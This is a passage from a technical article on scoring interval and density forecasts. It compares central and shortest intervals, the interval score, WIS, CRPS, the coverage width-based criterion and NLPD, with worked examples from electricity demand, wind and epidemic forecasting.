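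$$-\frac{u^2}{2}+u = -\frac{v^2}{2}-v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u = v+2$$

The interval must also contain 95% of the probability. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution,

$$\Phi(v)-\Phi(-v-2)=0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \approx 1.646$$

The ends are 0.026 and 5.187, and the width is 5.16.

The shortest interval is 26% narrower than the central one, although both have 95% coverage and come from the same distribution. A forecaster who switched from central to shortest intervals would look sharper without knowing more or changing the NLPD. The switch would matter to someone guarding against high values, because the outcome would exceed the upper end 5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

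Brehmer and Gneiting prefer central intervals, partly because they remain central after a change of scale. Exponentiating the ends of the central interval for the logarithm gives the central interval for the quantity itself. The shortest interval for the logarithm is −1.96 to 1.96, but exponentiating its ends gives the central interval for the quantity, with width 6.96, rather than the shortest one. Brehmer and Gneiting also prove that, for many realistic classes of distribution, no scoring function makes it optimal on average for forecasters to report their true shortest interval. Such scoring functions exist for central intervals because the ends are two quantiles.

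The choice of tails also affects interval length in conformal methods. *Asymptotic length of conformal prediction intervals under different tail allocations* (2026) concludes that equal tails are not generally a neutral choice, and that calibrating each end separately does not necessarily remove the effect.

When the outcome is a count, even the central interval may not be unique. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The lower end of a central 80% interval can be 0 or 1, and the upper end 2 or 3. All four combinations are valid, with widths from 1 to 3 and coverage from 80% to 100%.

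### Whether the widths follow the difficulty

Mean width doesn't reveal whether a forecaster widens the intervals on difficult evenings. Return to the winter evenings and summer nights of the previous section, with standard deviations of 1 GW and 0.3 GW in equal numbers. Here are three forecasters with the right means and 95% coverage overall:

| Forecaster | Winter width (GW) | Summer width (GW) | Mean width (GW) | Winter coverage | Summer coverage |
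|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width all year | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 90% | almost 100% |
| Correct in each season | 3.92 | 1.18 | 2.55 | 95% | 95% |
| Smallest possible mean | 3.50 | 1.40 | 2.45 | 92% | 98% |

Adjusting the interval widths to the season makes a large difference to the mean width. But the correct forecaster doesn't have the smallest mean width. An extra gigawatt of width adds more coverage in summer, when the outcomes are packed closely together, so the forecaster with the smallest mean width has narrower intervals than the correct forecaster in winter and slightly wider ones in summer. Selecting methods by mean width at a fixed overall coverage therefore favors those that undercover in the difficult cases.

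Constant width was common in early conformal methods. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) criticised existing methods for intervals whose width varied little or not at all, and proposed a method that adapts to the spread of the data. Constant widths can be detected from simple summaries. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the widths beside their average, and *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

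Gneiting and colleagues recommend showing interval widths in box plots, which they call sharpness diagrams, because an average is not enough when widths vary a lot. Each plot shows the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of one method's widths. They drew these plots for three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts from each method.

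The widths varied most for the simplest method, which added each of its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed. This method also had the worst CRPS of the three. Its 90% interval is roughly the range of those 19 errors. Even if the errors were independent and normal with a constant spread, sampling noise would give the widths a coefficient of variation of about 20%.

A box plot of interval widths can't separate useful variation from noise, because it doesn't use the outcomes. If the forecaster who is correct in each season swapped the winter and summer widths, the box plot would stay the same, but coverage would drop to 44% in winter and 72% overall. An evaluator can detect this by sorting the forecasts by width and comparing the coverage of the narrowest and widest intervals.

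*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) plots each interval's width against the distance from the new case to the nearest training case. This comparison doesn't require outcomes, but it relies on the assumption that cases farther from the training data are harder to predict.

### Comparing widths at the same coverage

Two forecasters with different coverage are hard to compare by width, because the one with narrower intervals may miss more often. Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, deal with this by rescaling the intervals. For each outcome, they calculate the factor by which the interval must be stretched or shrunk so that one end just reaches the outcome. They then multiply all of a forecaster's widths by a single factor, chosen so that the desired share of outcomes falls inside the intervals.

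The two forecasters from the opening section, for example, issued the same distributions except on Thursday. That day, the original forecaster's interval would have to stretch to 1.33 times its width, and the rival's shrink to 0.66 times its width, for an edge to fall exactly on the outcome.

| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage as issued | 80% | 100% |
| Mean width as issued (GW) | 3.33 | 3.72 |
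| Mean width rescaled to 80% coverage (GW) | 2.04 | 2.28 |
| Mean width rescaled to 100% coverage (GW) | 4.42 | 2.47 |

The original forecaster has narrower intervals at 80% coverage, but the rival's are much narrower at 100%. Navrátil and colleagues found such reversals in their own experiments, so they plot the miss rate against the width for every possible factor instead of choosing one coverage level.

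They also compare each method with intervals of constant width around the same predictions, at the same miss rate. In one simulated task with a miss rate of 5%, a Gaussian process (a method that infers a smooth curve and its uncertainty) had a mean width of 1.4, compared with 2.2 for constant intervals around its predictions. Quantile regression with boosted trees did worse than constant intervals around its predictions, with a mean width of 2.6 against 1.7.

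The rescaling factor of 1.33 comes from Thursday's demand, so nobody could have issued the rescaled intervals at the start of the week. An evaluator can estimate the factor from earlier outcomes and apply it to later intervals, but then the coverages match only approximately.

Rescaling also removes the error that coverage is meant to detect. Of the three earlier forecasters with equal expected NLPDs, the too-narrow and too-wide ones both have 3.92 GW intervals once rescaled to 95% coverage, the same as a correct forecaster, while the biased one has 5.83 GW intervals. Comparing widths at matched coverage therefore detects the bias but not the wrong spreads. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression* (2021) keeps both kinds of information by plotting width against the coverage requested and, separately, against the coverage achieved. The gap between the two curves shows the miscalibration.

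Comparing methods at the same coverage sometimes shows no difference in width. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) compared several ways of computing confidence intervals, which describe uncertainty about a fixed error rate instead of a future outcome. For error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, all methods with the same achieved coverage had the same width, so some intervals were narrower only because they contained the true error rate less often.

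The opposite approach, fixing the width and comparing coverage, needs no rescaling. If every forecaster must issue an interval exactly 2 GW wide, each scores best on average by placing it where they think demand is most likely to land. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that counting hits is essentially the only score with this property. But fixed-width intervals can't show how uncertain the forecaster is.

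## Turning coverage and width into one score

One way to combine coverage and width is to take the methods with the right coverage and pick the one with the narrowest intervals. Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation in which this rule picks the wrong method. They generated 100,000 forecasts of a series in which each value depends on the one before:

$$X_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_t + \left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}X_t\right)\varepsilon_t$$

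Here ε*ₜ* is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Given *Xₜ*, the next value is normal with mean *Xₜ*/2 and standard deviation σ*ₜ* = |1 + *Xₜ*/2|, so the series is much harder to predict at some times than at others.

They compared three rules for issuing 95% intervals, which came from earlier work by Kabaila and He.

| Rule | Coverage | Mean width | Mean penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
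| True conditional interval, *Xₜ*/2 ± 1.96σ*ₜ* | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same long-run interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest possible mean width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third rule's interval extends σ√(2 ln(7.36/σ)) on either side of the mean and has zero width once σ reaches 7.36. It covers 95% of outcomes when σ is 1, 82% when σ is 3 and 62% when σ is 5. It offsets the low coverage at large σ by covering 99% when σ is 0.3, where extra coverage adds little width. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule misguided, because the interval shrinks to a single value when the uncertainty is greatest.

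Any criterion that uses only overall coverage and mean width has this problem, as the winter and summer forecasts in the previous section showed.

### The interval score

The penalty in the table is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to papers by Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). For an interval from *L* to *U* with a nominal miss rate of α, it is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-U)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>U\}$$

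Lower scores are better. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside the interval. The penalty is the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α. The multiplier is 40 for a 95% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval.

In the demand forecasts from the opening section, Monday's interval was 3.92 GW wide and contained the outcome, so its score is 3.92 GW. Thursday's interval ran from 31.02 to 32.98 GW, and demand was 33.3 GW, which is 0.32 GW above the upper end. The penalty is 40 × 0.32 = 12.80 GW, and adding the width of 1.96 GW gives a score of 14.76 GW. Over the five days, the original forecaster averages 5.89 GW and the rival, who had no misses, averages 3.72 GW.

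To see why the multiplier is 2/α, suppose a forecaster raises the upper end by a tiny amount δ. The interval is wider by δ every evening, but on evenings when demand lands above it, the penalty falls by (2/α)δ. The expected change in the score is

$$\delta - \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\delta\,P(Y>U)$$

This is zero when *P*(*Y* > *U*) = α/2. If demand exceeds *U* more often than that, raising *U* improves the expected score, and if demand exceeds *U* less often, lowering *U* improves it. The same argument applies to the lower end. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles, provided the quantity has a finite mean. With a multiplier of 20 instead of 40, the best interval to report would be the central 90% interval.

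For a normal quantity with standard deviation σ, the correct 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68σ, of which 3.92σ is width and 0.76σ is penalty. The expected score is 1.19 times the width, so it would be 4.77 for the true conditional intervals in the simulation. The table has 9.55, so the figures in the 2005 report seem to include an extra factor of 2. This doesn't affect the ranking.

The interval score also separates the narrow, wide and biased forecasters, whose expected NLPDs were all 2.23 nats. Their expected interval scores are 8.88, 13.92 and 9.74 GW, compared with 4.68 GW for the correct forecast. The wide forecaster does worst because the penalty for width is proportional to the width in the interval score but only to its logarithm in the NLPD.

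Most of the noise in an average interval score comes from the few misses. For correct normal forecasts, individual scores have a standard deviation of 4.49σ, nearly as large as their mean, so the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of about 10%. An outcome five standard deviations from the forecast mean scores 125.5σ, and one such outcome among 100 otherwise ordinary ones raises the average by 26%.

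Other scores also encourage forecasters to report the true quantiles. One can apply any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the outcome and both ends of the interval before computing the score. With logarithms, a 5% miss adds the same penalty for a town as for the whole country. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, apart from rescaling, the interval score is the only one of these scores that treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when a constant is added to every value. Changing the units multiplies every interval score by the same factor, so it does not change the ranking.

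### From one interval to the whole distribution

The interval score uses only two quantiles of the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives demand a normal distribution with a 95% interval from 28.04 to 31.96 GW. Another reports the same interval but expects demand to be near one of its ends and almost certainly not near 30 GW. If demand is 30 GW, both score 3.92 GW. The score also doesn't depend on the shape of the forecast's tails. Two forecasters who report this interval get the same score even if one expects the highest 2.5% of outcomes to be just above 32 GW and the other expects them to be around 50 GW.

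Scoring more quantiles fills in the shape. The usual score for a single quantile forecast *q* at level τ is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss:

$$\text{QS}_\tau = 2\left(\mathbf{1}\{y\le q\}-\tau\right)(q-y)$$

For the 97.5% quantile, each gigawatt by which demand exceeds the forecast costs 1.95, and each gigawatt by which it falls short costs 0.05. Bosse (2025), in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, gives the link to the interval score:

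$$\text{IS}_\alpha = \frac{\text{QS}_{\alpha/2}+\text{QS}_{1-\alpha/2}}{\alpha}$$

On Monday the two quantile losses were 0.158 and 0.038. They add up to 0.196, and dividing by 0.05 gives 3.92, as before.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the average quantile loss over the median and both ends of several central intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) recommend it in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which they wrote for the American COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted a median and 11 intervals to the hub, with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%. Each interval score is multiplied by α/2, which cancels the multiplier of 2/α, so a miss by a given distance adds the same penalty at every level before averaging.

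With more and more evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If *F* is the cumulative forecast distribution,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx = \int_0^1 \text{QS}_\tau\,d\tau$$

The first integral compares the forecast with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If the forecast is a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error, so evaluators can use the CRPS to compare single-value forecasts with distributions. Monday's forecast had an absolute error of 1.2 GW and a CRPS of 0.75 GW.

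The CRPS penalises overconfidence much less than the 95% interval score does. On Thursday the original forecaster's CRPS was 1.02 GW and the rival's was 0.83 GW, but their interval scores were 14.76 and 3.92 GW. The 95% interval has a weight of only 0.025 in the WIS, so an evaluator who cares mainly about rare shortages may prefer to score that interval alone.

Unlike the log score, the WIS and the CRPS depend on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 patients need beds, the first forecast has the better log score, 9.37 nats against 9.69, because its heavier tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second has the better WIS because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. A hospital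 that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues argue that the second was more useful, though both would have left the hospital far short of 190 beds.

The WIS also splits into a part for width and separate penalties for forecasting too high and too low. Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare SARIMA, a seasonal time-series model, with KCDE, which estimates the distribution from similar past weeks, in a US flu forecasting contest during the 2016/17 season. The models' intervals were similarly wide, but SARIMA had larger penalties, so its average WIS was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25 for KCDE.

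SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered all of them, so coverage alone would have favoured SARIMA. KCDE's intervals were too wide for its errors, but those errors were smaller than SARIMA's.

### Multiplying width by a coverage penalty

Many engineering papers combine the two numbers differently, using the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) that Khosravi and colleagues introduced around 2010. Let *W* be the mean width, usually divided by the range of the outcomes, *c* the observed coverage and μ the nominal coverage. Then

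$$\text{CWC} = W\left(1+\mathbf{1}\{c<\mu\}\,e^{\eta(\mu-c)}\right)$$

The constant η sets how steeply the penalty grows. A typical value is 50. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses this value in the CWC, its primary measure of interval quality.

Because the penalty multiplies the width, zero-width intervals have a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even if they contain no outcomes and the exponential term is therefore about 4 × 10²⁰ (with η = 50 and a target of 95%). *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that neural networks trained on a loss of this form occasionally found that solution. The paper replaces the product with a sum, but notes that multiplication has the advantage of keeping the two terms on the same scale. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019),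 a paper on wind power, instead adds a small constant so that the criterion is not zero at zero width.

Avoiding zero-width intervals doesn't make the criterion proper. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, show that uninformative intervals with the correct average coverage can beat perfect ones. Their outcome lies between 0 and 1 with density 12(*x* − ½)², so it is usually near one end. The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC equals its width, about 0.97. A forecaster who issues the full range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single value 0.5 on the rest also achieves 90% coverage, but with a mean width and CWC of only 0.90.

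The interval score ranks these forecasters correctly. The true interval has an expected score of 0.98. The second forecaster's is 1.65, because the outcome is on average 0.375 from 0.5, and the penalty for a miss is 20 times the distance.

The CWC also jumps when coverage falls just below the target, because the multiplier goes from 1 to 2. In the simulation at the start of this section, the third rule's coverage of 94.98% would raise its CWC from 3.79 to 7.62 (without dividing by the range). The true conditional intervals would then win with 4.00, but only because the third rule fell short by 0.02 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.07. With 100 independent forecasts, a correct forecaster has a 38% chance of covering fewer than 95 outcomes, which multiplies the width by at least 2.65. A cautious forecaster would widen the intervals to avoid this.

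Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied to the criticism in *Closure to the Discussion*, a short note on how the criterion affected their published results and on alternatives to it. Others have continued to use the criterion. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses a modified version to choose how smooth a fitted curve should be. It sets η to 20 so that slightly low coverage is acceptable if the intervals are much shorter. The risk is smaller there because the criterion is only used to choose among a fixed set of smoothing settings, so nobody can submit a deliberately useless interval. But it could still favour a setting whose intervals are too narrow in the hardest cases.

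Replacing the product with a sum doesn't solve that problem. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) reviews a loss of this kind, whose coverage penalty comes from a binomial model of the number of hits. It finds the loss somewhat better justified than the original but still heuristic, with no theoretical guarantee.

### The trouble with shortest intervals

Adding width and coverage with fixed weights leads to Casella's paradox. Suppose an evaluator adds λ points per gigawatt of width and subtracts one point for each hit, so that lower scores are better. A single value has no width and practically never hits, so it scores 0. The correct 95% interval for a normal quantity has an expected score of 3.92λσ − 0.95, which is worse than 0 once σ exceeds 0.242/λ. The evaluator then prefers the single value to the correct interval. The third rule in the simulation is the best response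 to such a scheme when one hit offsets about 18.4 units of width.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) conclude in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that ranking interval forecasts may be an unsolvable problem. They consider an evaluator who knows the nominal coverage but not which quantiles the forecasters used. One forecaster's 90% interval might leave out 5% at each end, while another's might leave out 2% at one end and 8% at the other. If both forecasters have correct coverage and independent misses, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. But forecasters rarely have exactly correct coverage, so the evaluator needs a way to weigh coverage errors against width.

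Askanazi and colleagues want a score that trades coverage against width without falling into Casella's paradox and is best on average for the shortest interval with correct coverage. The evaluator must also be able to compute it without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues show that various popular scores each fail at least one of these conditions.

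A simple penalty for undercoverage is hard to set because the smallest penalty that doesn't encourage undercoverage depends on the distribution, which nobody knows. For a normal distribution, going from 95% to 94% coverage shortens the interval by 4%, so a penalty of less than 4% of the width per missing percentage point encourages forecasters to undercover. For Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same change shortens the interval by 7%, so the penalty has to be at least that large.

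The interval score fails for a different reason. In an example from Askanazi and colleagues, the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and its density falls steadily from a peak at 0 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10). They compare two forecasts with 75% nominal coverage:

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Central, with both ends slightly too high | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

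The second interval is wider and covers less, but has the better score because its ends are close to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which give the best expected interval score. The shortest interval starts at 0 and leaves out the upper quarter of the distribution, so its misses are larger.

This is a serious objection to applying the interval score to intervals of unknown type, but it is much weaker when the evaluator asks for central intervals in advance, as the COVID-19 hub did. The exact central interval would have scored 0.255, better than either interval in the example.

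Brehmer and Gneiting, writing partly in response to Askanazi and colleagues, explained why nobody had found a suitable score for shortest intervals. In one of their examples, adapted here to the demand scale, forecast A spreads 95% of its probability evenly between 30 and 31 GW and the other 5% evenly between 32 and 35 GW. Its shortest 95% interval runs from 30 to 31 GW. Forecast B is the same except that it spreads its 95% evenly between 30 and 32 GW, so its shortest 95% interval runs from 30 to 32 GW.

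If we mix a tiny amount of B into A, the range from 30 to 31 GW holds slightly less than 95% of the probability, and the shortest 95% interval jumps to 30–32 GW. A score that rewards honesty would have to give 30–31 GW a definite advantage under A, but favor 30–32 GW once even a trace of B is added. Expected scores can't do this, because they change gradually as the mixture changes.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend the argument to broader classes of distribution, including some for counts. But their proof for continuous quantities relies on gaps where the density is zero, so it doesn't rule out a score for distributions whose density is positive everywhere. They leave that case open, even for mixtures of normal distributions.

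Scores also can't make forecasters choose the shortest of several valid central intervals. In the earlier example with counts from 0 to 3, all four valid central 80% intervals have an expected interval score of 3, because narrowing the interval raises the expected penalty for misses by as much as it reduces the width. Interval scores still work for comparing forecasters of counts, but coverage tests may not work, because a perfect forecast's intervals can cover more than their nominal share of outcomes. With enough data, Christoffersen's tests would reject such a forecast.

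Askanazi and colleagues go further and suggest abandoning intervals in favour of full densities, which are more informative, easy to produce by simulation and comparable using the log score. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard full distributions as the gold standard, but support the use of interval scores in forecasting contests. The case for densities is strongest when forecasters have a model that produces them. When forecasts arrive as quantiles, evaluators can use the interval score or WIS without guessing the density between and beyond the reported values.

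### Training on one score and testing on another

Forecasters can also use these scores to train models, and the choice of score matters because models are wrong and data are limited. Lai, Linero and Yao (2026) studied this choice in *Predictive variational inference*. Ordinary variational inference approximates the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of a model's parameters given the data. Their method instead chooses a distribution of parameters whose predictions score best on a score the user picks.

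One experiment used 1,000 simulated observations from a regression with Student's *t* noise, in which different observations followed different coefficients. The model assumed normal noise. Only training on the interval score for 90% intervals consistently gave the correct coverage on test data. Training on the log score gave the best test log likelihood, and so the lowest NLPD.

Lai and colleagues then added outliers to the training data. With 4% outliers, training on the interval score was the most robust, followed by training on the CRPS. With 16%, training on the interval score did much worse, and the CRPS was the most robust overall. The likely reason is that a 90% interval can leave out 10% of the data, so it can exclude all the outliers at 4% but must widen to include some of them at 16%.

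They also tested the method on real datasets with standard Bayesian models. For a model of people's earnings, training on the interval score instead of the log score improved the interval score by 2.5% on held-out data. But the total log score worsened from 289 to 1,046 nats on average and varied greatly between runs. With a more flexible distribution of parameters, it worsened only from 283 to 310 nats. Interval-score training does not directly constrain the density between or beyond the two quantiles, so a model can have good intervals and still give some outcomes very little density.

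Training on the interval score did not always give the best interval score. For a model of household radon levels, ordinary variational inference had a slightly better score on the held-out data, 35,635 against 37,071. Training on the interval score was also slow, taking 57 minutes on the earnings model, compared with 10 for the CRPS and 4 for the log score.

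## How the three numbers fit together

Gneiting and colleagues advise forecasters to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. An evaluator who follows this advice first rejects any forecaster whose stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, then picks the remaining forecaster with the narrowest distributions. The log score ranks forecasters in a single step. Whether the two methods pick the same forecaster depends on how the evaluator defines calibration and measures sharpness.

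### Four forecasters with the same coverage

The opening section's simulation of 10,000 rounds compared a forecaster who knew μ, the mean of each outcome's distribution, with one who always issued the long-run distribution. Gneiting and colleagues call them the ideal and climatological forecasters, and they also included two others.

The unfocused forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin, then forecasts an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up by 1 for heads or down by 1 for tails. The last forecaster, from a 2001 example by Hamill, also knows μ but passes the job to one of three students at random. One student states a mean 0.5 too high, another states a mean 0.5 too low, and the third states the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1.

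| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals | Log score (nats) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Width and both scores rank the forecasters in the same order, but coverage barely distinguishes them. More rounds wouldn't help, because the exact coverage of the 90% intervals is 90% for three of the forecasters and 89.4% for Hamill's forecaster.

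The unfocused forecaster has the right coverage because the errors at the two ends cancel. After heads, the 90% interval runs from 1.34 below μ to 2.34 above it, so 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above. After tails, these shares swap. Coverage is 90% either way, and over many rounds 5% of outcomes fall beyond each end. The errors cancel at every other quantile too. If the forecast's quantile at level *p* is μ + *x* after heads, it is μ + *x* − 1 after tails. The shares of outcomes below these quantiles are Φ(*x*) and Φ(*x* − 1), which average exactly *p* because the forecast after heads is an equal mixture of those two curves.

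With Hamill's forecaster, the students' coverage errors offset one another. The 90% intervals of the two biased students cover 86% of outcomes, and those of the third cover 97%. Gneiting and colleagues calculate that the cumulative distribution of the PIT values never differs from the uniform distribution by more than 0.0032.

Comparing the average forecast with the record of outcomes reveals the flaws in both of these forecasters. The outcomes have a long-run variance of 2, but the average of the unfocused forecasts has a variance of 2.5 and the average of Hamill's has one of 2.4. The climatological forecaster passes even this check, so only width or a score can show how little that forecaster knows.

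### Wind speeds at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues also tested their approach on the wind-speed forecasts for the Stateline wind farm from the section on interval width. Each method produced 5,136 forecasts. The simplest method, persistence, adds recent errors to the latest wind speed. The autoregressive method fits a daily cycle and a standard time-series model, and gives its forecasts as normal distributions. The regime-switching space-time (RST) method also uses readings from two other towers in the region and switches between models depending on the state of the atmosphere.

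| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width of 50% intervals (m/s) | Width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| RST | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 |

On the coverage of the 90% intervals alone, the autoregressive method ranks first and RST last. But the autoregressive forecasts are too wide in the middle, so their 50% intervals cover 55.6% of outcomes. The RST intervals cover slightly too few outcomes, and with so many forecasts the shortfall is probably not due to chance. If the errors were normal, widening the RST intervals by about 5%, to 5.56 m/s, would correct this and still leave them much narrower than the others.

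Most of the RST method's sharpness therefore comes from better information. It had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive method in all seven months of the study, which would happen with probability 1/128 if the two were equally good and the months independent. A log score would not have worked here because the persistence forecast is a list of 19 values with no density, and the autoregressive method moves any probability of negative wind speeds to a speed of exactly zero.

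The ranking of the two weaker methods by width also depends on the interval level. Persistence has narrower 50% intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90% intervals.

### From width to NLPD

For a normal forecast, the 95% interval has width *W* = 3.92σ, so ln σ = ln *W* − 1.366. Write *z* for the standardised error, (*y* − μ)/σ. Substituting into the formula for the normal log score gives

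$$-\ln p(y) = \ln W + \frac{z^2}{2} - 0.447$$

where the constant is 0.919 − 1.366. Averaging over *n* forecasts,

$$\text{NLPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln W_i + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 - 0.447$$

The identity is exact for any set of normal forecasts, good or bad. For the two demand forecasters in the opening section, it gives:

| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log width | 0.950 | 1.089 |
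| Half the mean squared standardised error | 0.877 | 0.370 |
| Constant | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| NLPD (nats) | 1.380 | 1.012 |

The rival's wider interval on Thursday added 0.139 nats through the width and saved 0.507 through the errors.

If normal forecasts have uniform PIT values, the standardised errors follow a standard normal distribution and their mean square is 1. The identity then becomes

$$\text{NLPD} = \text{mean log width} + 0.053$$

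Ranking calibrated normal forecasters by NLPD gives the same order as ranking them by mean log interval width. A forecaster who learns enough to halve every width and stay calibrated lowers their NLPD by 0.69 nats.

The average log width matters here, rather than the average width. In the section on interval width, the correct seasonal forecaster has a larger mean width than the forecaster who minimised mean width, but a smaller geometric mean width (2.15 GW against 2.21 GW). If both issue normal distributions, the correct forecaster also has the better expected NLPD (0.82 nats against 0.84).

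Coverage sets a lower limit on the error term, although it does not appear in the identity. A miss has a squared standardised error of at least 3.84. If 5% of the outcomes are misses, the error term, which is half the mean squared standardised error, is at least 0.096, and the NLPD is at least the mean log width minus 0.351. Coverage sets no upper limit on either, because it does not measure how far outside the interval the misses were.

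Evaluators can also use the identity to check published results that leave out the standardised errors. Papers usually report the mean width, and its logarithm is at least as large as the mean log width. Substituting the log of the mean width for the mean log width in the identity therefore gives a lower bound on the mean squared standardised error. The original forecaster's NLPD of 1.38 and mean width of 3.33 GW give a lower bound of 1.25, and the true value is 1.75. From these two figures alone, a reader could conclude that the errors were larger than the distributions implied.

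For other shapes, *z*²/2 becomes a different function of the error and the constant changes. If a forecaster always uses the same shape, rescales and shifts it correctly, and is right about it, the NLPD is still the mean log width plus a constant:

| Shape | Calibrated NLPD minus mean log width |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.051 |
| Normal | 0.053 |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | −0.077 |
| Laplace | −0.097 |
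| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | −0.521 |

A negative constant means that the distribution concentrates more of its probability in a small part of the 95% interval, so comparing the widths of distributions with different shapes can be misleading. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* argues for measuring sharpness by entropy instead of width, because a forecast with two narrow peaks can have a wide interval. Suppose a forecaster expects demand to be close to either 28 or 32 GW, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.1 GW around each value. The 95% interval is 4.33 GW wide, compared with 3.92 GW for a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 GW, but the entropy is 1.61 nats lower.

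### Calibration given the forecast itself

A more general result holds for every shape, but it requires a stronger kind of calibration. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, calls a forecaster auto-calibrated if, on the occasions when they issue a particular distribution *F*, the outcomes follow *F*. The expected log score on those occasions is then the entropy of *F*, by the definition of entropy. Averaging over all the distributions that the forecaster issues gives

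$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLPD}] = \mathbb{E}[H(F)]$$

An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected NLPD is therefore their mean entropy.

The ideal and climatological forecasters are auto-calibrated. Hamill's is not, because the forecasts with a standard deviation of 1.3 are always too wide. An evaluator could see this by sorting the forecasts by width. The unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated either, but the evaluator would have to sort its forecasts by their centre to see it. When the centre is 2, μ is either 1.5 or 2.5, and 1.5 is more common, so the outcomes average only 1.62.

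The converse of the entropy result is false. The unfocused forecaster's forecasts are not auto-calibrated, but by symmetry its expected NLPD and mean entropy are exactly equal, at 1.53 nats.

Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extends the result to forecasters who are not auto-calibrated:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration}$$

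For the log score, uncertainty is the entropy of the long-run distribution of outcomes. Resolution is the average amount by which conditioning on the forecast reduces this entropy. Miscalibration is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the distribution of outcomes given the forecast to the distribution the forecaster stated.

Pohle illustrates the decomposition with the same outcomes as the simulation, for which uncertainty is 1.766 nats. One new forecaster gets the sign of μ wrong. Another sees μ only with added noise (with variance 0.5 here) but treats the noisy value as exact. The table also shows two corrections for the noisy forecaster. Widening increases the forecast variance from 1 to 1.5 to match the actual errors. Pohle's recalibration also moves the forecast mean a third of the way towards the long-run mean, so a variance of 1.33 is enough.

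| Forecaster | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | Resolution | Miscalibration | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 95% | 3.92 | 0.347 | 0 | 1.419 |
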